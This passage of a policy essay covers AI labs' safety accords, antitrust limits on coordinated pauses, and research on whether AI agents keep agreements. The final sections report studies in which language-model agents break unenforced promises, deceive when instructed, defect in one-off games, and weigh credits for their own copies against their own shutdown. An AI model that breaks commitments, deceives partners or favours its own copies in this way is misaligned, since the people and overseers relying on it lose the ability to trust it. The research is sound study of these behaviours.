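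The duty to shut down a failing system comes closest, among the five arrangements, to a rule that stops work. Its value depends on what counts as failing and who decides, and BetaKit reports neither a threshold nor a clear means of enforcement. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies an outsider can ask questions, issue warnings or publish findings, but cannot stop anything. The reported terms of the accord and the Paris call do not give outsiders that power either.

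### A standards body without a regulator's powers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could turn such general promises into specific tests. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had already launched, but this is unconfirmed.

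Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Certification could fill a gap in the White House accord, which lets each company pick its own auditor.

The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* that the companies have not yet decided whether the authority would also test models itself. One argument for doing so is that the government's testing centre may lack the money and technical capacity to examine the most advanced models.

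The plan follows a proposal Hassabis made in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects their records, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules.

FINRA's power over its members comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to a registered association. In practice, that means FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

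An expelled broker therefore loses most of its business. In the payoff table's terms, its outside payoff *w* falls towards 0, and a δ of 0.4 is enough for it to keep the rules. A developer expelled from a purely private body could keep training and selling models. If it still earned 2.5 per round, it would keep the rules only with a δ of at least 0.8. It could also resign as soon as an investigation began, whereas a broker that left FINRA would have to stop dealing with the public.

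The developers first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and that the companies have not said what enforcement powers the private version would have. The relative success of the American nuclear industry's scheme, which has a government regulator behind it, suggests that government backing matters.

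Funding is a smaller difference between the body and FINRA. Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of compute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA also gets most of its money from fees on the firms it oversees. But a founder of a voluntary body could respond to a harsh inspection by withholding its fees and carrying on as before, which a broker can't do. With only three founders, losing one might severely weaken the body.

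A private body could gain more power later. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and that legislators made it binding only afterwards. Large customers or governments might also refuse to buy models that lack the authority's certificate, which would lower *w* without any law on membership. Both routes would take time, however, and the race in Gan's example lasts 18 months.

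### Would joint rules entrench the largest firms?

Some smaller developers think the leading companies are using safety to protect their position. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect.

AI Central applies this argument to the White House accord. The largest companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and boards that oversee their AI work. If the accord becomes law, these companies will have written the rules and will already meet them, while smaller companies and developers that publish their model weights will have to build all of this from scratch. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign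 in similar terms. Ferguson is also one of the four officials who lead the new Super Intelligence Force.

Some signers of the July statement resent being suspected of hidden motives. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere, and suspects that people look for such motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. He is probably right about his colleagues, but sincere people can still write rules that happen to suit their employers, so answering the objection requires examining the rules.

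Some safety rules favour large companies much more than others do. Audits have fixed costs, which weigh most heavily on small companies. A limit that applies only to the most capable models instead holds back the leaders while others catch up, so companies that cared only about their lead would have little reason to ask for one. They might well want a limit on every developer's rate of progress, though, because it would preserve the existing gaps. Amodei's proposal could take either form, depending on which companies it covers.

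The accord is more open to the criticism that it entrenches the leading companies, because it requires audits but doesn't limit how fast they move. But AI Central probably overstates how little the accord requires of them. The six companies have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, and they would hardly need that long if they all already had a suitable one.

Gomez's company, Cohere, signed the Paris call, accepting independent testing and disclosure alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies he had accused two months earlier. This fits his claim that the dispute is about who helps write the rules. The planned standards authority could address that objection by giving smaller developers a vote on its standards before it adopts them.

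### Missing signatories and the race with China

Each arrangement lacks important companies or governments. The heads of Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting with Amazon founder Jeff Bezos but did not sign the accord, nor did Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed the Paris call, which remains open to them.

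The accord sets no limit on the pace of AI development, so Zuckerberg and Huang could both sign it. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, and Huang had called the predictions of disaster irresponsible. Barrett's work on environmental treaties leads us to expect this trade-off between broad membership and ambitious terms.

A law would solve the problem of absent American companies, since it would bind them even if they had signed nothing. Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, takes this view in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. He supports the employees' statement and wants mandatory rules, especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biological risks. But Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and no American law can bind a developer in China.

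Trump's main argument against slowing down is competition with China. He holds that the United States must keep its lead, and Business Standard quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Amodei partly agrees. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement are unlikely.

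Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works for a limit that China also accepts. If only American companies slow down, the amount of their lead they lose depends on how much they slow and for how long. At three quarters of its former speed, a company loses three months of progress a year to a rival that keeps its pace, so a six-month lead would last two years. A brief, mild slowdown might therefore leave American companies ahead even if China doesn't join, but an open-ended one would not.

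In agreements with China, Amodei would start with the terms that are easiest to accept. ABC News reports that he thinks the most feasible term is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects joint testing of models before release to be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Joint testing of finished models would be the nearest equivalent for AI. A speed limit on AI development would require inspectors to examine the research itself, where checks are still least reliable.

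## May competing developers lawfully agree to slow down?

An agreement between rival AI developers to slow down could well be illegal in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, because competition law exists largely to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back. A developer may slow down on its own, and a government may order every developer to slow down.

The risk of a lawsuit weakens a commitment even if nobody sues. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause dependable, such as verification and consequences for defecting, also help to prove that competitors made an agreement. Companies that fear a lawsuit therefore have reason to keep their promises vague and avoid inspecting one another. They also can't count on a court to help them collect a forfeit, because the contract itself may be unlawful.

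Suppose each developer faces an expected legal cost of *L* in every round of cooperation, up to and including the round of a breach. With the original payoffs, each then gets 3 − *L* per round while both cooperate and 1 per round after cooperation ends. The minimum δ for keeping the commitment rises from 0.5 to 2/(4 − *L*). It is 0.67 when *L* is 1, and when *L* is 2, no δ below 1 is enough.

### What the law prohibits

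Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. A joint pause looks like a limit on output because the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products.

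A court might still judge a pause by its effects. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes do this when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game.

Even then, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who say competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered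 by test results, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the companies.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, customers and other businesses can all bring antitrust cases. A promise by the federal agencies not to sue therefore gives only partial protection. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so a company with a 10 per cent chance of losing such a case would pay, on average, 30 per cent of the plaintiff's losses.

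The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. Alaga and Schuett say in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that even discussing plans to pause could violate it, though the EU exempts some categories of cooperation between competitors. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support pacing. The invitation doesn't change the law, but it may make it safer for the companies to talk.

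### From sharing warnings to pausing together

The legal risk rises as developers move from exchanging technical information to deciding together what they will build or sell. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws the line in roughly this place, and Felstead's assessments are similar:

| Form of cooperation | What developers do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Report incidents, weaknesses and defences | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
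| Common testing standards | Design shared tests or test one another's models | Fairly low, if the standards don't shut out competitors |
| Joint release conditions | Agree on what a model must satisfy before release | Uncertain, and higher if they also agree on dates |
| Coordinated pause | Agree to stop training or releasing certain models | High |

Cybersecurity provides a precedent for sharing safety findings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. A 2015 law exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. An AI developer could similarly warn its rivals about a method for getting past a model's safeguards. It should leave out its next model's planned release date, because rivals could use that date to coordinate their own releases.

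The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and to organisations that set standards. Courts must weigh the effects of the activities it covers, and participants that notify the authorities can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. Felstead thinks jointly designing safety tests would probably qualify.

Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models. Like their 2025 exercise, the agreement would not cover unreleased models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have excluded unreleased models in 2025 partly because they feared regulators, though they may also have wanted to protect commercial secrets.

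Shared conditions for releasing models are harder to classify. If developers adopt the same test but each decides for itself whether to release a model, the arrangement resembles a technical standard. If they also promise one another to withhold every model that fails, they have agreed to restrict what they sell. Leaving the decision to each developer is legally safer but less reliable, since a company under pressure can reinterpret its results or stop using the test.

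### A pause triggered by a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out a coordinated pause in some detail. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers are told, and they pause work on similar models too.
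4. The developer contains the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards, while the others take any precautions they need.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how badly a model must do to fail or what makes another model similar, so an actual agreement would have to define both.

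Suppose A's model fails a safety test because it can help design pathogens. B must then stop training a similar model, even if that model has passed every test so far. This is sensible if similar models tend to develop the same abilities, but it also means one company's test result restricts a competitor's output.

The scheme comes in four versions. The last column gives Felstead's view of each:

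| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Little |
| Mutual agreement | The other developers | The developers together | Considerable |
| Common auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still real |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | None |

If developers slow down only because of public pressure, they promise one another nothing, so there is no agreement to prosecute. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because a company may care more about money or prestige than about criticism. To stay within the law, developers would also have to decide independently, without discussing their plans. A promise can easily involve more than independent action. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project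 that is close to building human-level AI first, and to start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance.

A mutual agreement adds contractual penalties and an independent arbitrator for disputes. Both are useful for deterring a breach, as discussed in earlier sections, but a developer could still decide to pay the penalty and carry on working. A mutual agreement is also the version most likely to count as an outright restriction of output.

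With a common auditor, each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, who tests all their models and tells everyone when to pause. Alaga and Schuett consider this version particularly promising. They expect the separate contracts to avoid the antitrust problem, but stress that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is more doubtful, because one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. This doubt seems justified, since each developer signs on the understanding that its rivals are bound too. However, an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies a better argument that a court should judge the pause by its effects.

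A law requiring developers to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A regulator could also demand evidence of compliance and impose fines, which rivals can't easily do themselves. But legislation takes time, and Alaga and Schuett warn that developers might lobby for weak rules.

Competition law also limits what developers can do about a company that refuses to join. Alaga and Schuett advise developers not to retaliate against outsiders. A joint refusal to deal with outsiders, similar to the trade restrictions Barrett considered for treaties, would add to the developers' legal risk.

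### Would guidance be enough?

Between 2025 and 2026, Felstead became more pessimistic about a joint pause. The 2025 paper stresses that most safety cooperation would probably survive in court, and that much of the harm comes from legal uncertainty, which discourages companies from trying to cooperate. In June 2026, Felstead wrote that even if developers solved the verification problem, their lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

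Proposals from both 2025 and 2026 would create a narrow exception. Congress could amend the research act, which doesn't protect restrictions on output, to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review. Congress could also pass a law modelled on the cybersecurity exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one that would protect exchanges of "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models, though that wording suits incident reports much better than a promise to stop training.

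Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. The old guidelines would have been little help to the leading developers anyway, because the "safety zones" covered only groups with at most 20 per cent of a market, or research projects with at least three comparable independent rivals. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

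A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suggests that developers may fear the last answer, which would draw attention to their plan without telling them whether the department would sue. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intentions, and it doesn't stop anyone else from suing.

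### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He didn't think that work needed a waiver, according to Business Today.

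These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety in general, whereas *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request as covering discussions of joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI can be right that companies may exchange warnings without a waiver, even if Anthropic is right that they would need one to agree on such limits.

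Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, responded on 15 September. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objected that the two together would protect established companies from challengers. However, Felstead notes that Ferguson had opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines, so he is not hostile to all guidance.

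The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet with any frontier developer but said none had asked, as Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

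Outside experts mostly oppose an exemption too. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety and security is already lawful, Mondaq reports. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the anonymous views of a group of antitrust specialists, most of whom rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. They disagreed about whether the law allows safety to outweigh a loss of competition. One trusted the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation, while another thought the engineers' case arguably barred courts from weighing safety against competition at all.

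A lawsuit may test the question before the agencies clarify it. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other paying customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would reduce the value of customers' subscriptions. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

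The companies can reasonably reply that the public endorsements named no speed or date, which makes them weaker evidence of an agreement. But that vagueness also makes them poor commitments, and the lawsuit gives developers a reason to keep them vague. The lawsuit is a particular problem for conditional commitments, because a public promise to slow down "if the others do" is easy to portray as an offer to competitors.

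### When a slowdown protects the leaders

It is reasonable to be suspicious of a pact, because the payoff table doesn't show why each developer gains 2 from joint restraint. The gain could come from a lower risk of disaster, or from spending less on research while charging customers the same price. In the second case, the developers gain at their customers' expense.

Test-triggered pauses are also open to manipulation. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors. A developer that was behind might do the same to catch up if each company had its own auditor. They recommend transparent testing and whistleblower protection, because such a deception would probably need several teams to take part.

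Open membership would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because any developer that met published safety conditions could join and smaller companies would have a say in the rules. But open membership wouldn't help customers if all the members agreed to improve their products more slowly. It also wouldn't help small companies if the agreed limit preserved the leaders' advantage.

Outside auditors can prevent other abuses if the companies can't overrule or replace them. Such auditors can decide whether a danger is real without letting competitors see one another's plans, and can end the pause when the reason for it has passed. Their tests would also need to be narrow enough that a failure in one area, such as biology, didn't halt unrelated products.

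Government supervision is the strongest answer because it gives the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the slowdown. Officials would need the power to approve, reject or end a pause. Government encouragement alone does not protect the companies, and the subscribers stress in their complaint that no agency had compelled the companies to act. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing laws protect such agreements only in part, which makes the government's involvement important.

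Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a lawful route. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry to support national defence, and gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead suggests studying whether it could cover safety cooperation. An administration would have to see a slowdown as serving national defence to use the law for one, which is unlikely for now because Trump opposes slowing down.

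## Do AI agents keep agreements with one another?

People keep or break the promises discussed so far on behalf of a company or state, but AI agents may soon carry out some of these promises. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task for its owner with little supervision. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the examples of agents that manage a person's bank account or negotiate supply contracts. Two developers could also use agents to exchange incident reports or check each other's use of compute. Agents with different owners often have partly aligned interests, so the payoff table can describe their dealings too.

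### What changes when the parties are software

Reputation and retaliation can enforce an agreement only if whoever breaks it is still around to suffer for it. An owner can delete an agent that cheated and start an identical one under a new name, or restore it to a state with no memory of the deal. If new partners cooperate at once with an agent they don't recognise, the threat of ending cooperation no longer deters cheating. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, add that repeated dealings may not sustain cooperation if an agent gives no weight to the reputation of its later copies.

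Copying can also make agents easier to predict. If a hundred agents run on the same weights and instructions, a breach by one is evidence of how the others will behave. But an owner can change the instructions without changing the weights, and a partner may not notice. Penalising the owner is therefore safer, for instance through a deposit that the owner loses if any copy breaks the agreement.

Software also has an advantage over people and companies. Others can, in principle, inspect how it makes decisions before they deal with it.

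### Cooperating in a single round

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that letting programs read each other's source code can make cooperation stable in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. After reading the other's code, each program cooperates (keeps the commitment) or defects (breaks it). The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

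Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate this with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the original payoffs, CliqueBot and a program that always defects get the following:

| | B submits CliqueBot | B submits "always defect" |
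|---|---|---|
| **A submits CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A submits "always defect"** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, so both programs cooperate. If B instead submits a program that defects, the texts differ, so A's CliqueBot defects too and B gets 1 instead of 3. No other program can get B the 5, because CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The players can therefore cooperate without a later round or confidence in each other's goodwill. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though, because a player gains nothing by submitting CliqueBot against a program that always defects.

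CliqueBot is fragile because an extra space in one program's source code is enough to prevent cooperation. DupocBot avoids this problem by searching for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can cooperate with programs whose code is quite different from its own, and they can't exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that the other program will cooperate.

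What two DupocBots do is less obvious, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that both cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough. Their argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The system can prove the "if" sentence because DupocBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of that statement. The theorem then implies that the system can prove the statement itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

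Small changes in a program's design can have surprising effects. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Although this rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's, two CupodBots defect against each other, because the same self-confirming logic lets each prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem by showing that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot while DupocBot defects, so their owners would get 0 and 5, respectively. Someone who judges a program by how generous its rule sounds could therefore approve one that does badly even against its own copy.

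Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead of proofs. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. At ε = 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets a payoff of 5 in one game out of 20 and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, so its owner would do better to submit one that cooperates. This equilibrium is robust because it depends on how the other program behaves rather than how it is written.

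### Why neural networks don't fit the theory

These results assume that each player can predict what the other's program will do by reading its text. Nobody can predict a language model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the problem to understanding the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons but still can't explain most of what they do. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, all of which the owner could change after an inspection. A rival given the weights to inspect could also run the model.

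Agents may still learn something about one another, such as which company trained them or how they behaved in tests. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight simple programs, each of which received partial information about its opponent. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with met a set threshold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 50 per cent, programs could cooperate once the information removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while a threshold of 100 per cent required complete information.

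However, a theorem in the same paper shows that if each player can switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. An agent could therefore reveal much about itself and still be unreliable if its owner can secretly change the one decision that matters.

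The same forum post suggests that agents too complex to understand one another could jointly build a more capable system to judge whether each means to keep its word. The gains from the agreements it made possible would have to exceed the resources needed to run it. Another option is a chain of trust, in which a third agent that both understand vouches for each to the other.

### Agents that write readable programs

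Owners could also have a language model write a short program and let that program make the decision. This works only if something guarantees that the program the other side reads is the one that runs. To test whether models could understand such programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed them 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88 per cent correctly when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that use chance, as Oesterheld's does.

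In a second experiment, agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent could rewrite its program nine times after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the agents instructed only to maximise their payoff took moderate advantage of those instructed not to deceive.

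However, each program played ten rounds at a time, so ordinary reciprocity could explain the cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon switched from programs that read the opponent's code to variants of tit-for-tat. The experiment shows that models can write cooperative programs, but it doesn't test whether they can reach Tennenholtz's result in a single round.

The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could last. In a more complicated game, in which players gather coins and can lower an opponent's score by taking certain ones, the plain maximisers replaced both other types.

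### Which arrangements make language models cooperate?

*CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest recent comparison. It tested six models on four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player has reason to defect. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Each was instructed to maximise its own points. The table puts their results on a scale from 0 per cent (the result if everyone defects) to 100 per cent (the result if everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results after the more successful models have gradually replaced the others.

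| Arrangement | How it works | All six models equally common | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | New partner each round, whose recent record is visible | 32% | Not calculated |
| Fuller reputation | The records of the partner's past partners are visible too | 23% | Not calculated |
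| Mediation | Players may let a third party move for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. *Corrupted by Reasoning (2025)* described models that reason before they answer as free-riders in public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect with or without such reasoning, so turning it off wouldn't stop them from defecting.

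Reputation was much less effective at producing cooperation than repeated interaction with a single partner, which is a problem for agents that will mostly deal with strangers. When models could see their partners' records, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with a newcomer that had no record, so an agent benefited little from a good record. Showing models more information slightly reduced cooperation, perhaps because they handled long records badly.

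With a fixed partner, varying the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent made little difference to cooperation. For the payoffs in that test, reciprocity can sustain cooperation when the chance is at least 50 per cent. The result therefore doesn't show whether models would cooperate less if the chance were so low that the threat of retaliation became too weak.

Mediation resembles program equilibrium, but the players rely on a third party instead of reading each other's source code. For example, a mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player stays out to exploit its partner, the mediator defects against it. The agents themselves proposed the mediators' rules and voted on them.

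A contract changes the payoffs directly. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to its partner, a player gets 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the partner does. In this game, 81 per cent of the contracts the models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the partner did.

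The experiment enforced these payments automatically, so the high score for contracts shows that models can design and accept good terms, but not that they would keep a promise they were free to break. The agents could refuse a contract at the start but could not leave it later, so the experiment did not test how they would respond to a better payoff elsewhere.

### Promises and punishment without enforcement

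*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise (2026)* tests whether AI agents keep promises that nothing enforces. Agents publicly announce what they will do in a one-off game, then choose their move. The paper concludes that frontier models easily break such promises out of self-interest. Game theory predicts this in a prisoner's dilemma, where an announcement doesn't change the payoffs. An announcement could be more useful in an assurance game, where agents only need confidence that the others will cooperate.

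The paper also classifies broken promises by whom they hurt, which a simple count would miss. An agent breaks its word if it announces one move and then switches to another that is better for everyone, but a partner has less to fear from it than from an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects for the payoff of 5.

Cooperation and promise-keeping can also diverge over time. *When Agents Lie (2026)* tracks agents' promises through repeated games and criticises earlier work for measuring only whether agents cooperate. An agent that announces it will defect and then does so is uncooperative but honest, and its partner can prepare. In the terms used for developers, this is closer to exit than to breach.

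Language models also seem to respond to punishment differently from people. In a public goods experiment with human players, the option to punish one another raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games (2026)* repeated the game with models of several sizes, and the option lowered their final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. How much an agent punished others was also almost unrelated to whether it had been punished in the previous round. Punishment deters free riding only if it falls on free riders, but some of these agents punished high contributors more than low ones. One model with 32 billion parameters aimed its punishment at low contributors, so the problem may be smaller in more capable models.

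### Concern for others or expected return?

An agent may help another because it cares about the other agent or because it expects something in return. The motive matters because an agent that expects a return may stop helping once it has nothing to gain. Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to infer the motive from agents' choices rather than from the reasons they give.

In this experiment, each agent earns credits for completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for upkeep. An agent whose balance falls below zero is shut down permanently. In one example, one agent has 9 credits and the other has 20. The first agent can choose 1 credit for itself and none for the other, which leaves it with zero after upkeep. It can also choose nothing for itself and 100 credits for the other, but then its balance falls to −1 and it is shut down.

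The researchers varied how they described the other agent, for example as a copy, as a different model with similar goals, or as one that spends its spare credits on video games. They also varied whether future partners would see the agent's choices. If an agent becomes more generous when others are watching, it probably expects something in return. Finally, they sometimes replaced the credits with tasks of a kind the agent tended to choose. Such tasks are less useful for getting favours later, so giving them away is better evidence of concern for the other agent.

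In a third setting, the agent learned that it was in an evaluation that would run many times, with its score being the average number of credits a model earned. An agent that can predict what its copies will do might then cooperate with them to raise the average.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are private | Most generous to agents described as close to itself | Some concern for every kind of agent | Generous to almost every agent |
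| Future partners see the choices | Gives away more credits and preferred tasks | Gives more to agents unlike itself | Little change |
| Many runs, scored on average credits | Much less generous | Less generous | Favours credits for its own copies |

Sol appears to combine concern for agents close to itself with an interest in its reputation. It valued credits for a copy or for an agent with similar goals as highly as credits for itself. It was more generous with credits and tasks when its choices were public, but no more willing to accept its own shutdown. GLM behaved similarly, although it gave some weight to keeping every kind of agent running.

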